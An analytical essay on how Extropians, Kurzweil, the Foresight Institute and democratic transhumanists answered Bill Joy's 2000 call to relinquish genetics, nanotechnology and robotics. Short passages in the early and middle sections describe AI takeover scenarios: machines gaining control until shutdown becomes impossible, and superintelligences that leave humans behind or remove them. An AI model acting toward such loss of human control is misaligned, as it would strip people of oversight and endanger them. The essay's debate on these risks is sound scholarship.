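# How transhumanists answered the call to relinquish dangerous technologies: libertarian, democratic and existential-risk positions

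## What did Bill Joy ask humanity to give up, and who were the transhumanists who replied?

Relinquishment is the proposal that humanity should stop developing technologies that are too dangerous, by limiting its pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. The computer scientist Bill Joy made the proposal in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*. He was concerned with genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (including artificial intelligence), which he called GNR. Transhumanists, who hold that people may and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, hoped to do so through the same three fields. Almost all organised transhumanists rejected the proposal, though their reasons differed and sometimes conflicted.

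Joy was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology. He had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems, where he was chief scientist, and helped develop the programming language Java. Reiss called the essay a "Cassandra cry" in *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, a 2003 *Wired* interview with Joy.

Joy dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar and got part of the draft of Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Kurzweil foresaw people gaining near immortality by merging with robotic technology. Joy was most troubled by a passage Kurzweil quoted from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. The passage imagined machines that do everything better than people do. If people let the machines make decisions, it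 argued, they would hand over more and more of them because the results were better. Without anyone meaning to surrender power, the systems that keep society running would become too complex for people to manage, and switching them off would amount to suicide. If humans kept control, it would belong to a small elite that no longer needed anyone else's labour. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but that his argument was worth confronting. The roboticist Hans Moravec supplied a market version of it, also without assuming malicious machines, in which robot industries compete for matter, energy and space and drive their price beyond what biological humans can pay.

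### Why these three fields

Joy's central claim was that robots, engineered organisms and nanoscale machines are dangerous because they can reproduce themselves. "A bomb is blown up only once," he wrote, but one robot can become many. He knew the problem from computer networks, where runaway replication at worst takes down a network, but copies of these machines and organisms would be loose in the physical world.

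Joy also argued that GNR would be easier to misuse than the technologies behind earlier weapons. Building a nuclear weapon takes raw materials that are almost impossible to get and information that governments guard closely, and biological and chemical weapons programmes have tended to need large-scale activity. GNR would need no large facilities or rare materials, so an individual or small group could cause a catastrophe with knowledge alone, which Joy called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". This would increase the number of people who could cause a release, and replication would make even a single release enormous. Joy thought commerce made matters worse because companies were developing GNR for profit and had no financial reason to publicise the dangers, whereas governments had developed the weapons of the 20th century in their own laboratories.

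Joy's main fear about genetics was an engineered plague, released by accident, in war or as an act of terror. His main fear about robotics was that robots would replace humans. He had expected progress in computer chips to hit physical limits around 2010, but new work on molecular electronics (circuits whose elements are single molecules) persuaded him that it could continue for another 30 years. Engineers could then build machines by 2030 that were a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He thought an intelligent robot might be possible by that date, and that robots that make evolved copies of themselves would be only a small step further. Joy had tried for 20 years to make software as reliable as he wanted, without success, and he suspected that people overestimate their ability to design things.

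Much of the later quarrel was about nanotechnology. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described machines on the scale of molecules that build things by controlling how atoms fit together. The Foresight Institute's *Looking Forward*, a chapter of a later book that Drexler co-wrote, compares the idea to an automated factory full of conveyor belts and robot arms, but something like a million times smaller and a million times faster. Drexler called the basic machine an assembler. Joy repeated the promise that assemblers could make practically any product at no more than the cost of wood, and he thought the breakthrough needed to build them was quite likely within 20 years.

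An assembler that can make almost anything can presumably make another assembler, and thirty doublings turn one machine into more than a billion. Drexler himself warned in 1986 that tough artificial "bacteria" could outcompete real ones and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Nanotechnologists called this the gray goo problem. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical work on such devices, instead uses the term "global ecophagy", which it defines as requiring robots that copy themselves, function on their own in the natural environment, and turn living matter into more robots across the whole planet.

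Researchers disagreed from the start about whether nanotechnology needs machines of that kind. At a Stanford symposium in April 2000, with Joy on the panel, the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle pointed to a design in which the machines receive their instructions by broadcast and so cannot run entirely on their own. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, went further, arguing that systems that do not replicate themselves would be simpler and more efficient for manufacturing, and that talk of goo had hampered rational debate. The chemist Richard Smalley held that non-biological assemblers were impossible. If Drexler's later view is right, manufacturers have no reason to build a dangerous replicator, and an accident becomes much less likely. His view is less reassuring about someone who wants to build one, and deliberate misuse was half of Joy's case.

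### What giving them up would take

Joy gave no probability of his own for human extinction but cited two estimates. The philosopher John Leslie had put the risk at 30 percent or more, and Kurzweil thought humanity had "a better than even chance of making it through", adding that people had always accused him of optimism. These estimates are weak support, because Joy attached no period to Leslie's figure, which makes it hard to interpret, and Kurzweil's phrase fits any risk below one half. Joy also pointed out that neither estimate covers horrible outcomes short of extinction. The essay contains no measured probability, but its argument can still hold, since it requires only a risk big enough to outweigh the benefits.

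Joy dismissed the alternatives before proposing relinquishment. He argued that colonising space would leave most people behind, and that the danger might follow those who left. Drexler had proposed an active nanotechnological shield, a sort of immune system for the biosphere. Joy replied that nothing could prevent the shield from developing autoimmune problems and attacking the biosphere itself. He expected shields against robots and engineered organisms to be just as dangerous as what they guarded against, and doubted that anyone could build them in time. Transhumanists would challenge him strongly on this point, because the case for giving up the technologies is considerably weaker if defences can work.

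Joy called for "relinquishment" but did not say exactly how much he wanted to give up. He wrote of "certain GNR technologies", and he was not asking for an end to all genetic engineering. He thought golden rice, a crop engineered to provide vitamin A, was probably a good thing if its developers took proper care. But he never listed the lines of research that should stop or gave a test for telling which technologies are too dangerous. He did explain that the limits had to cover knowledge as well as devices because ideas, unlike uranium, need no mining or refining, and people can copy them freely and cannot take them back once they spread.

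Joy cited as a precedent the United States' unilateral decision to stop developing biological weapons. The reasoning was that these weapons take enormous effort to create but rogue states or terrorists could then easily duplicate them, so a country that made them would add to the threats against itself. Joy saw the same restraint in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. He also saw a lesson in the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 proposal for international control of nuclear technology that the United Nations never adopted.

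Applying this restraint to GNR would require inspection. Joy argued that verification gets harder as forbidden work becomes harder to distinguish from legitimate work. Nuclear technology was easier to verify because its military and commercial uses are reasonably separate, and because inspectors can detect atomic tests and measure radioactivity. GNR lack those advantages. Inspectors would have to work in cyberspace as well as at physical sites, under a regime like the one for biological weapons but on an unprecedented scale. Joy conceded that this would reduce people's privacy and freedom of action, and that they would resist it strongly. He suggested new forms of intellectual property protection so that companies could tolerate the openness. Scientists and engineers would adopt a strong code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath and would report violations even if they suffered serious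 personal consequences.

The precedent only partly fits Joy's proposal. The United States gave up a class of weapon that had no consumer market, and it continued biological research. Joy asked for restraint in fields where, by his own account, commercial and military uses are not clearly separate and companies expected to make fortunes. He called verification a difficult "but not an unsolvable" problem, though his essay only outlines a solution.

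### The transhumanists around 2000

The people who answered Joy belonged to a small movement that communicated largely by email. The biologist Julian Huxley had used the word "transhumanism" in 1957 for the human species transcending itself, but the organised movement dates from the late 1980s and 1990s. In *Transhumanist Declaration*, Nick Bostrom (1998), then a philosopher at the London School of Economics, defined transhumanism in one sentence, for use in conversation, as the philosophy "that we can and should use technology to overcome our biological limitations".

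The Extropy Institute, in California, was the oldest of the organisations discussed here. The philosopher Max More founded it with Tom Bell, and "extropy" was coined to mean the opposite of entropy. The Lifeboat Foundation's retrospective, *The Principles of Extropy*, dates the founding to 1990, while More (1997), in *Extropy Institute*, gives 1992. The later date is safer because More was the institute's president and was writing only five years after the event. Both accounts agree that the Extropians' email list began in 1991, and the magazine *Extropy* had first appeared in 1988, so the discussion was older than the institute. It was also much livelier than the institute's size would suggest, and the third conference, in August 1997, drew 165 people.

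The Extropy Institute's politics were easy to see. *Extropy Institute information* (More, 1997) advertised articles on how to move beyond "centralized, bureaucratic government" and how to abolish income tax. One of the institute's principles was "Spontaneous Order", the idea that free people produce order without direction from above.

Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association (WTA) in early 1998, partly as a home for transhumanists of any political view. In *Announcement*, posted on 2 February, Bostrom (1998) stated the aim of making transhumanism a mainstream academic discipline and promised to tell the public about "the benefits, but also the risks" of the technologies. In *Transhumanist Principles 2.1*, a draft from that March, Bostrom described transhumanism as politically neutral and said it would be tragic if a disaster or war involving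 advanced technologies extinguished intelligent life. Some transhumanists had therefore written about their fear of extinction two years before Joy's essay. Bostrom reported in *(Fwd) WTA Update 4* that the association had about 650 members by July 1999.

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was founded a few months after the essay. Its name refers to an idea about superintelligence, an intellect that far exceeds human performance in nearly every domain. The statistician I. J. Good had argued in 1965 that a machine able to surpass people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, which would leave human intelligence far behind. In the institute's version, preserved in the blog entry *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004), people create a smarter-than-human mind by enhancing the brain, linking brains to computers or building an AI. That mind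 creates smarter ones, and the process snowballs. The institute named this event the Singularity after the centre of a black hole, where current physics breaks down, because human models of the future likewise break down once it contains minds smarter than ours.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an independent researcher who was then 20, wanted to reach the Singularity through AI. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) described a "seed AI" that would improve itself until it could decide what to do next. He published the first version on 1 January 2000, three months before Joy's essay, so the project did not begin as a reply to Joy.

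Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the institute's founding by Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins to 27 July 2000. Accounts agree on the year but differ somewhat on the purpose. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as the organisation was renamed in 2013, says in its history that the founders meant to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and that Yudkowsky realised only between 2000 and 2003 that aligning such an AI with human values would be a problem. Timelines, drawing on tax forms, gives the mission for 2000 to 2006 as creating a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's term for an AI designed to want what is good for people and to keep wanting it as it improves itself. The accounts may conflict less than they seem, since an organisation files such a form after the year it covers, and Yudkowsky had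 published a long work on Friendly AI by mid-2001.

Sorting these people into libertarian, democratic and risk-focused camps is therefore partly hindsight. Extropians already went by that name in 2000. But few observers in July 2000 would have seen the co-founder of an institute for speeding up AI as a spokesman for caution, and James Hughes, a sociologist at Trinity College in Connecticut, did not name democratic transhumanism until 2002. The camps also shared an organisation. *WTA Officers and Membership* (Hughes, 2002) lists Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Hughes on the same board. Max More replied to Joy within weeks, while Yudkowsky and Bostrom worked out their positions between 2000 and 2002.

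Max More urged people to embrace the technologies and trust open, fast-moving societies to deal with the dangers. Hughes wanted democratic governments to regulate them for safety and make sure everyone could have the benefits. Yudkowsky and Bostrom shared Joy's fear of extinction but thought relinquishment was the wrong remedy. Yudkowsky wanted to build a safe superintelligence before nanotechnology matured, and Bostrom wanted protective technologies to arrive before the dangerous ones.

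## Why did the Extropians say "embrace, don't relinquish"?

Max More replied to Joy in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (7 May 2000) that humanity could not give up these technologies and should not want to. He argued that trying to relinquish them would fail and leave careful people defenceless. It would also be unethical, because it would prolong disease, ageing and death. More mentioned a third objection, that relinquishment would in practice bring authoritarian control and still not achieve its purpose, but left it for a later reply.

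Eleven days later he sent the media a press release, *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy* (More, 2000), in which he charged at the outset that Joy "would have us give up our future" and named Kurzweil and the artist Natasha Vita-More as allies. *Wired* printed responses from 85 readers in its July issue. In *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), a member of the Extropians' email list reported with disappointment that most were favourable to Joy.

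### Why More expected a ban to fail

Joy hoped that "we could agree, as a species" to hold back. More considered it obvious that six billion people would not, because the technologies offered them huge material and medical benefits as well as new means of attack and defence. He pointed out that nuclear weapons had spread even though they are terrifying and relatively easy to detect. Joy himself had conceded that GNR would be harder to inspect than nuclear technology. More asked how governments that had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons would stop every company, government and hidden group in the world from developing GNR.

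More then argued that if only some people gave up a technology, they would mostly be the responsible ones, and dangerous abilities would stay with those he described as full of hatred, resentment and authoritarian ambition. He called this unilateral disarmament and hoped that Joy would never become a successful Neville Chamberlain of 21st-century technology. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded to prepare for nanotechnology, made the same point in its guidelines for the field. It argued that a 100 percent effective ban could in theory avoid the risks, but that a 99.99 percent effective ban would leave the technology to the 0.01 percent who evaded it.

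More concluded that open societies must develop the technologies faster, because only the most advanced knowledge could protect them from attacks and accidents that began elsewhere. He wanted better nanotechnological defences, quicker ways to decode and deactivate engineered pathogens, and more thought about how to limit a runaway superintelligent AI.

The nuclear precedent is weaker than More made it sound. Only about eight states had nuclear weapons in 2000, 55 years after the first test, so controls may well have slowed the spread even though they hadn't stopped it. The Foresight guidelines also give evidence that researchers sometimes accept limits. Privately funded laboratories kept submitting their work for review under the US rules on recombinant DNA (genetic material that scientists have spliced together), although they didn't have to. The guidelines also suggest that moral repugnance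 may have held back biological weapons, which are fairly easy to make. These cases suggest that people can agree to limits to varying degrees, but they involved narrow rules or an unpopular kind of weapon, so they don't show that people would accept limits on whole fields of research.

The step from "some people will cheat" to "we should go faster" needs better support than More gave it. Faster research makes open societies safer only if defenders gain more from it than attackers do. Joy had argued that knowledge, unlike uranium, is easy to copy and impossible to recall. Open societies publish a great deal of it, so an attacker could learn from the same research that was meant to stop the attack.

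More could have drawn some support from *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas 2000), which listed physical limits on how fast runaway replicators could consume the biosphere: their need for energy and scarce chemical elements, the speed at which they could spread, and the heat they would give off. Freitas thought the most important limit was people's determination and readiness to stop the replicators. That is a good reason to work on defences against them, but a weaker reason to speed up nanotechnology as a whole, and it has no bearing on AI.

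### Disease, ageing and Pascal's Wager

More objected to relinquishment on ethical grounds because genetic engineering, nanotechnology and interfaces between bodies and machines offered remedies for illness and starvation. Implants were already restoring some people's hearing and sight. He could not reconcile deliberately prolonging such suffering with "any plausible ethical perspective". Above all, he wanted to cure ageing. He wrote that he too worried about human extinction, and saw it happening every day, one person at a time, in a "serial extinction" that people excuse because it has always been with them. He predicted that people would someday wonder why crowds had protested against genetically modified crops but never demonstrated for faster research on ageing.

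In weighing these benefits against the danger, More compared Joy to the 17th-century philosopher Blaise Pascal. Pascal had argued that people who cannot tell whether God exists should believe anyway, since believers give up little and may gain an infinite reward, while disbelievers gain little and may face eternal damnation. More granted that extinction is an "utterly rotten" result, though not as bad as eternity in Hell. He agreed that relinquishment would be the rational and moral choice if it could drastically reduce the odds of extinction with little sacrifice. But he objected that Joy, like Pascal, had biased the argument by assuming that the safe option would require little sacrifice and would work.

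The disagreement is easier to see as a calculation. Let *p* be the chance that relinquishment succeeds, *r* the amount by which success would reduce the probability of extinction, *L* the loss if extinction happens, and *B* the benefits people would forgo. Relinquishment is worth trying only if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *B*

More put the chance of success at "practically zero". That alone doesn't rule out the attempt, because *L* may be enormous. Suppose *p* is 1 percent and *r* is 30 percentage points, which would remove the entire risk that Joy quoted from John Leslie. The attempt would then lower the probability of extinction by 0.3 percentage points. With six billion people alive, that would save 18 million lives on average. Roughly 50 million people were dying each year around 2000, so if the forgone technologies would have prevented most deaths, a delay of less than six months would lead to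 as many deaths. But extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. For anyone who counts them, *L* is far larger than six billion lives, and even a tiny chance of success can justify the attempt, as in Pascal's Wager.

More escaped this result by adding that a partial ban would "frighteningly increase the chances of disaster". If a failed attempt adds *h* to the probability of extinction, the condition becomes

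(*p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *h*) × *L* > *B*

When *p* is close to zero and *h* is not, the part in brackets is negative. Attempting relinquishment then makes extinction more likely on balance, and the worse extinction is, the stronger the case against the attempt. More's argument would then hold even if the technologies had no benefits. If *r* is 30 percentage points and *h* is 3, relinquishment reduces the risk only when its chance of success is above about 9 percent. If *h* is only 1 point, a chance of about 3 percent is enough. These numbers are illustrations, since More gave no estimates except that relinquishment's chance of success was near zero.

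His conclusion therefore depends mostly on *p* and *h*, and *h* is easier to dispute. If reckless developers rely on what the best laboratories publish, restraint in those laboratories would slow the reckless ones too, and even a ban that some developers evaded could reduce the danger. More would answer that restraint would also slow the defences. Neither he nor Joy had evidence about which effect was larger. A critic could also object that a ban that delayed a dangerous technology by 20 years might save a great many lives, even though it would have failed by More's standard.

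More probably overstated *B*. He wrote as if Joy would stop all progress in robotics, AI and related fields, whereas Joy had asked for limits on only some of that work. More's two objections are also in tension, because a ban that nobody obeys does not deprive anyone of a cure. Billions of people would lose the benefits only if the ban largely worked. For both objections to hold, law-abiding countries would have to stop their research and lose the cures while dangerous people elsewhere carried on. That is plausible, but the ban would then not cause the full loss of life.

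The two men also disagreed about what would count as a loss. Joy feared that robots would replace humanity. In *Re: The Future Doesn't Need Us*, written when few Extropians had read Joy's essay, a member of their mailing list distinguished the end of "humanity as we know it" from the end of any intelligence that resembles humans. Extropians hoped to become something other than biologically ordinary people, so they were working towards part of what Joy wanted to prevent.

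### Why survival was not enough

More's case so far depends on forecasts, and better evidence could overturn it. But he also wrote that relinquishment might be wrong even if, contrary to his view, it "improved our odds of survival". He argued that it would not be the most ethical choice for people who value the free search for knowledge and intellectual, emotional and spiritual progress. To More, Joy seemed to value safety, stability and caution above everything else, while More himself valued challenge, the relief of humanity's old ills and "the drive to transcend our existing limitations".

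This part of the essay relies on Friedrich Nietzsche. Joy had quoted his remark that trust in science cannot come from calculating its usefulness, given how dangerous the "will to truth" keeps proving to be. More replied that Joy had Nietzsche backwards, because Nietzsche liked the danger that the search for knowledge posed to dogma and its comforts. He cited Nietzsche's prophet Zarathustra, who says that cautious people ask how man may be preserved, while he alone asks how man shall be overcome. More suggested reading Nietzsche's "overman" as the transhumans who would emerge when people merged with the technologies Joy feared. More may well have understood Nietzsche better than Joy did, but Nietzsche could still be wrong about human extinction.

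In the calculation, More was adding the loss of free inquiry to *B*, on top of the lost cures. He thought that giving up free inquiry would be bad in itself and would make humanity less worth saving. A modest version of this view is easy to accept, because people often take small risks with their lives to make those lives better, and a society might reasonably do the same. But More did not say how much extra risk of extinction he would accept, and his view becomes much harder to defend as that risk rises. Extinction would also end the search for knowledge, so someone who cares about progress over centuries has a strong reason to put survival first.

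The Extropians' own principles raise a further difficulty about consent. *Order Without Orderers* (More, 1991), an article for the magazine *Extropy*, accepted that people who experiment on themselves must not interfere with the paths other people choose. *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0* (More, 1998) asked that Extropians "be free to evaluate potential risks and benefits for ourselves". This is a good argument for letting adults try an unapproved drug, but not for letting them build self-replicating machines, because an escaped replicator would endanger billions of people who had never agreed to the experiment. A consistent libertarian could therefore support some restrictions on the technologies Joy feared, to protect people from harm by others.

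The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who admired the Extropians' boldness, attacked this side of their thought a few months later. Goertzel (2000), in *The Extropian Creed*, called More's outlook a mixture of Ayn Rand's individualism and Nietzsche. More had written that the Extropian version of the overman would overflow with benevolence. Goertzel found that hard to reconcile with a remark by Moravec, another hero of the movement, that it doesn't matter what people do because they will be left behind "like the second stage of a rocket". The criticism applies better to the movement than to More's reply to Joy, where he explicitly rejected Moravec's picture of the future.

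### What More conceded, and why he wanted to merge with machines

More's essay grants several of Joy's concerns about dangerous technologies, although Hughes (2002), in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, claimed that Extropians generally dismissed such dangers. More wrote that transhumanists "must continue to address" the danger of an unfriendly AI whose abilities grow explosively, and he called for preventive measures against rogue AIs. He also accepted that people might voluntarily give up inherently dangerous methods where safer ones exist. Drexler, for instance, had long recommended nanomachines that stop working without an ingredient that is rare in nature. More thought such designs could reduce accidents, although reckless or hostile developers would refuse to use them.

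He called genetic engineering an "insignificant danger" compared with nanotechnology and runaway AI, and left it out of the discussion. He gave no reason for this judgement, which fits poorly with his call in the same essay for faster work on deactivating engineered pathogens.

Max More proposed that humans should merge with AI. In Moravec's forecast, superintelligent machines first serve people, then leave them behind, and at worst remove them as an annoyance. More preferred Kurzweil's forecast, in which people gradually add computer and robotic technology to themselves and become superhumanly intelligent. He borrowed the software industry's slogan "embrace and extend". He wrote that old-fashioned dominant companies had tried to suppress inventions that threatened them, whereas Microsoft and Cisco absorbed them. Humans, as the dominant species, should do the same. People would connect their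 bodies directly to sensors, displays and computers, and would build the new machines into their organisations and economies. More argued that the faster and more continuously they did so, the smaller the risk of runaway AI would be. Humans and machines would never become opposing sides, because the machines would "become part of us".

The plan depends on attaching each advance in computing to people about as soon as it appears. If engineers can build a capable independent AI before anyone knows how to connect a brain to one, the merger comes too late. Merging would also protect only those who did it, and More did not discuss what would happen to people who could not afford to or did not want to. Nor would it make people kinder. More did recognize this last problem, and proposed using the new technologies to "debug human nature", starting with research on emotions and motivation. People who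 could refine their own psychology might resist the corruption that power brings. But he gave no reason to expect that this knowledge would arrive before the weapons did, or that the people who most needed to change would choose to.

### Kurzweil and fine-grained relinquishment

Kurzweil had first alerted Joy to these dangers, and his reply was closer than More's to Joy's view. In *Promise and Peril*, published on 23 October, Kurzweil (2000) reported that he often ended up defending Joy against sceptics who thought the technologies impossible. He argued that these sceptics wrongly assume progress will continue at its present rate, when it is accelerating. He estimated that the 21st century would bring as much progress as 20,000 years at the current rate. He also expected that a routine biotechnology laboratory would soon be able to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb, whereas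 More considered genetic engineering a minor danger.

Kurzweil wrote that he and Joy disagreed about the "granularity" of relinquishment, meaning how broad a range of technology to give up. Kaczynski wanted to renounce all technology, while Joy would give up broad areas such as nanotechnology. Kurzweil thought even that was unworkable, because the general trend towards smaller devices leads to nanotechnology. Many unconnected groups are pursuing it for different reasons, so no one could cancel it as a single project. He quoted Kaczynski's observation that modern medicine depends on progress in chemistry, physics, computing and other fields, so nobody can keep the good parts of technology and discard the bad. He argued that abandoning a broad field would be economic suicide for those who did it and would drive the work underground, where terrorists might have a monopoly on deadly expertise.

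Kurzweil instead proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which developers would give up particular dangerous designs but continue working in the field. His main example was the Foresight Institute's rule that nanotechnologists should not build anything able to copy itself in a natural environment. Another was a ban on replicators that carry their own instructions for replication. Merkle's broadcast design would comply with this ban because its replicators would receive their instructions from a secure central server, which could withhold them.

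The Foresight Institute began drafting its guidelines at a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999, more than a year before Joy's essay. Drexler and Merkle took part, as did Greg Burch, later vice president of the Extropy Institute. The guidelines recommend several independent safeguards. Devices should depend on a fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, and should stop working on a set date. Developers should encrypt a replicator's blueprint so that any copying error scrambles it, which would stop the machines from evolving. They should also record every replication and share the means of production only with others who accept the guidelines. When Foresight discussed a new version in May 2000, it invited Joy, who suggested requiring developers to carry insurance. Joy and his critics could evidently work together on particular rules even though they disagreed about giving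 up whole fields.

Such rules would burden the industry very little if, as Drexler later argued, manufacturing does not need replicators. But the guidelines were voluntary, and they work best against accidents, because someone who wants to release a replicator will not build in an expiry date. The drafters knew this and hoped that later versions would be specific enough to serve as a basis for law, with random inspections and stiff penalties. Six years later, *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) still presented a draft.

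Kurzweil did not expect fine-grained relinquishment to be enough. In his letter to *Wired*, quoted in *Responses to Joy in Wired*, he wrote that it would "give us more time to develop the necessary defensive technologies". In *Promise and Peril* he added professional ethics, oversight by regulatory bodies, technological "immune systems" and computer-assisted police surveillance, and admitted that surveillance would be hard to balance with privacy. More also favoured ethical guidelines and oversight, but thought they could only be piecemeal and concluded that open societies must accelerate. Kurzweil expected acceleration anyway and gave the state a specific role in managing it, though he generally opposed state control. At a Carnegie Mellon University debate, in newspaper excerpts reprinted by the Foresight Institute, he argued that preventing the disaster Joy feared would mean stopping all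 technological development, which would probably take militaristic state control.

Kurzweil's evidence that defences can work came from computer viruses. When these self-replicating programs first appeared, some people feared they would destroy the networks they spread through. Defences evolved alongside them, and Kurzweil put the damage at less than 0.1 percent of the benefits of computers and networks. Computer viruses don't kill people, but he thought this strengthened his case. He argued that many people write viruses and society responds in a relaxed way because the stakes are low, and that society would respond far more vigorously to a lethal replicator.

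The comparison is less comforting than he suggested. Computer defences improved because viruses kept getting through and engineers learned from each one. An average loss of 0.1 percent is tolerable when every loss is small and people can repair it. If a replicator could kill most of humanity, engineers might not get a second chance to stop it, and greater effort does not guarantee that their first attempt would work.

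### From "Spontaneous Order" to "Open Society"

The Extropians distrusted bans before their quarrel with Joy. They took much of this distrust from the economist Friedrich Hayek, whose work More cited in *Order Without Orderers*. A spontaneous order is a pattern that nobody designed, such as a language, an ecosystem or a market. It arises when many separate elements follow suitable rules, and More thought the essential rules for markets were property rights. He argued that no central planner could match a market, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people, changes before anyone can collect it, and often consists of skills that people cannot put into words. Prices pass on what people need to know without anyone having to understand the whole. More applied this argument to transhumanism, reasoning that governments that could not plan an industry would certainly fail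 to plan human evolution. He wanted to abolish the laws that restricted experiments with transformative technologies, and to begin by dismantling the US Food and Drug Administration.

Relinquishment looks bad from this point of view because some authority would have to decide in advance which lines of research were too dangerous, with far less knowledge than the researchers, and then supervise laboratories worldwide. But the argument is weaker when the risk is human extinction. Markets correct mistakes because those who make them lose money and others learn from the result. More wanted property rights to make people pay for harm to others, chiefly through restitution. Nobody can pay restitution for human extinction, and no price reflects the risk of it beforehand. Forbidding one dangerous design also takes much less knowledge than running an economy. More had also written that planned orders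 have their place, so his premises leave room for a few firm rules.

More had softened the doctrine by the time he answered Joy. The "Spontaneous Order" section of the 1995 Extropian Principles looks forward to evolving away from democracy, as well as from feudalism and authoritarianism, towards power shared among autonomous agents. At one stage More planned to replace it with "Self-Ownership", as he told the list in *Re: The Extropian Principles*. On 11 October 1998, in *Re: Extropian Principles 3.0* (More, 1998), he explained that he still thought markets usually worked best but no longer wanted to make them essential. He would accept even an economy without money if it preserved freedom and experiment, but not a "Stalinist transhumanism". Ten days later he announced in *Extropian Principles 3.0: Final (?) version now up* (More, 1998) that "Open Society" had replaced "Spontaneous Order".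 More's messages show that the change came 18 months before Joy's essay, although Hughes dates it to 2000.

The new principle shares its name with a book by the philosopher Karl Popper that More put on his reading list. The principle supports free speech, criticism, experiment and the rule of law, and favours many small reforms over one grand plan. More uses the same vocabulary in his reply to Joy. He praises "open societies" and attacks the suppression of knowledge, but does not argue from free markets. He also leaves unclear who would pay for the defences he wanted against nanotechnology and engineered plagues. Protection against a plague benefits people whether or not they have paid for it, which is the standard reason for governments to provide it.

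The position softened a little further after the exchange with Joy. In 1998 the principles held that suppressing bad ideas by force was more dangerous than the ideas themselves. More (2003), in *Principles of Extropy*, wrote only that suppression "can be as dangerous". The 1998 text also rejected all coercion for the good of the whole, but More's 2003 text made an exception for "self-protection". He did not say how far this exception went, but Joy had asked for limits on the same ground.

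The Extropians' campaigning, meanwhile, became more combative. In June 2001, at the Extropy Institute's fifth conference in San Jose, Vita-More launched the Progress Action Coalition, or Pro-Act, to organise resistance to opponents of new technology. *Techies vs. Neo-Luddites* (Angelica, 2001) reported that its targets ranged from Joy to Greenpeace and the Green party. Burch told the conference that conflict with such groups was unavoidable because the limits they wanted were incompatible with individual autonomy. Robert Bradbury drew applause when he said from the audience that opponents had the blood of billions of people on their hands. Vita-More was milder, and told Angelica that many of the opponents' concerns were "valid to a degree". In *ANNOUNCE: Progress Action Coalition* (Vita-More, 2001), she wrote that she had spoken with leading figures at Greenpeace and other critical organisations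 before the launch, and that the coalition's first project was a moderated email forum. A speaker at the conference warned against the precautionary principle, which calls for protective measures before science has fully established a harm. After another Extropian meeting in 2004, More proposed in *The Proactionary Principle* that the burden of proof should instead fall on whoever wants to restrict a technology.

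## Why did democratic transhumanists want regulation instead of bans or free markets?

Democratic transhumanists agreed with Max More that a ban on dangerous technologies would fail, but they trusted democratic regulation, rather than markets or voluntary guidelines, to keep people safe. James Hughes did the most to develop this position, between 2002 and 2007, building on documents that the World Transhumanist Association's founders had drafted before Joy's essay appeared.

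Bostrom wrote the Transhumanist Declaration with several dozen collaborators, including More and other leading Extropians. The 1999 text, which Hughes reprinted, argued that people are more likely to turn new technology to their advantage if they are open to it than if they try to ban it. The Declaration repeated the extinction warning from Bostrom's 1998 draft principles, and said it would also be tragic to lose the benefits through "ill-motivated technophobia and unnecessary prohibitions". It called for forums for rational debate and "a social order where responsible decisions can be implemented".

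Hughes read that last phrase as support for democracy and public policy, though the wording is weaker than that. The Declaration doesn't mention governments, laws or elections, and its drafters declined to support any party or platform, so More could accept it without changing his mind about regulation. But the phrase "unnecessary prohibitions" allows that some prohibitions may be necessary, and someone would have to decide which ones.

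The association's 1999 list of frequently asked questions (FAQ) was more political. It said that most technologies would probably become cheaper, but that only the rich might afford the first drugs or devices for raising intelligence, which would then make them richer. The FAQ argued that a society that objected to this should tax and redistribute wealth, and perhaps pay for genetic enhancement through social security, rather than ban the technology.

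*The Transhumanist FAQ* (Bostrom, 2003) summarizes the replies to Joy. Most resemble More's, but a different one is that the poorest people may accept more risk from technologies that could improve their lives. This is a fair objection to a ban drawn up by rich countries. It is less convincing when the risk is extinction, because the poor would bear the risk of everyone else's experiments whether they accepted it or not. Bostrom also noted that people have too little selfish reason to pay for reducing this kind of risk, because those who don't pay benefit too.

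### A third axis in politics

Hughes (2002), in *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0*, argued that two kinds of disagreement had organised 20th-century politics in industrialised countries. One was economic, about taxes, trade unions and the welfare state. The other was cultural, about religion, nationalism, women's equality and civil liberties. A person's views on one economic issue predicted their views on other economic issues well, but predicted their cultural views poorly.

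Hughes thought quarrels over biotechnology were adding a third political axis, which he called biopolitics. Transhumanists stood at one end and the people he called bio-Luddites at the other. Bio-Luddites rejected genetically modified food, "designer babies" and much longer lives as violations of the natural order. Transhumanists would give rights to any intelligent "person", human or not, while bio-Luddites reserved them for human beings.

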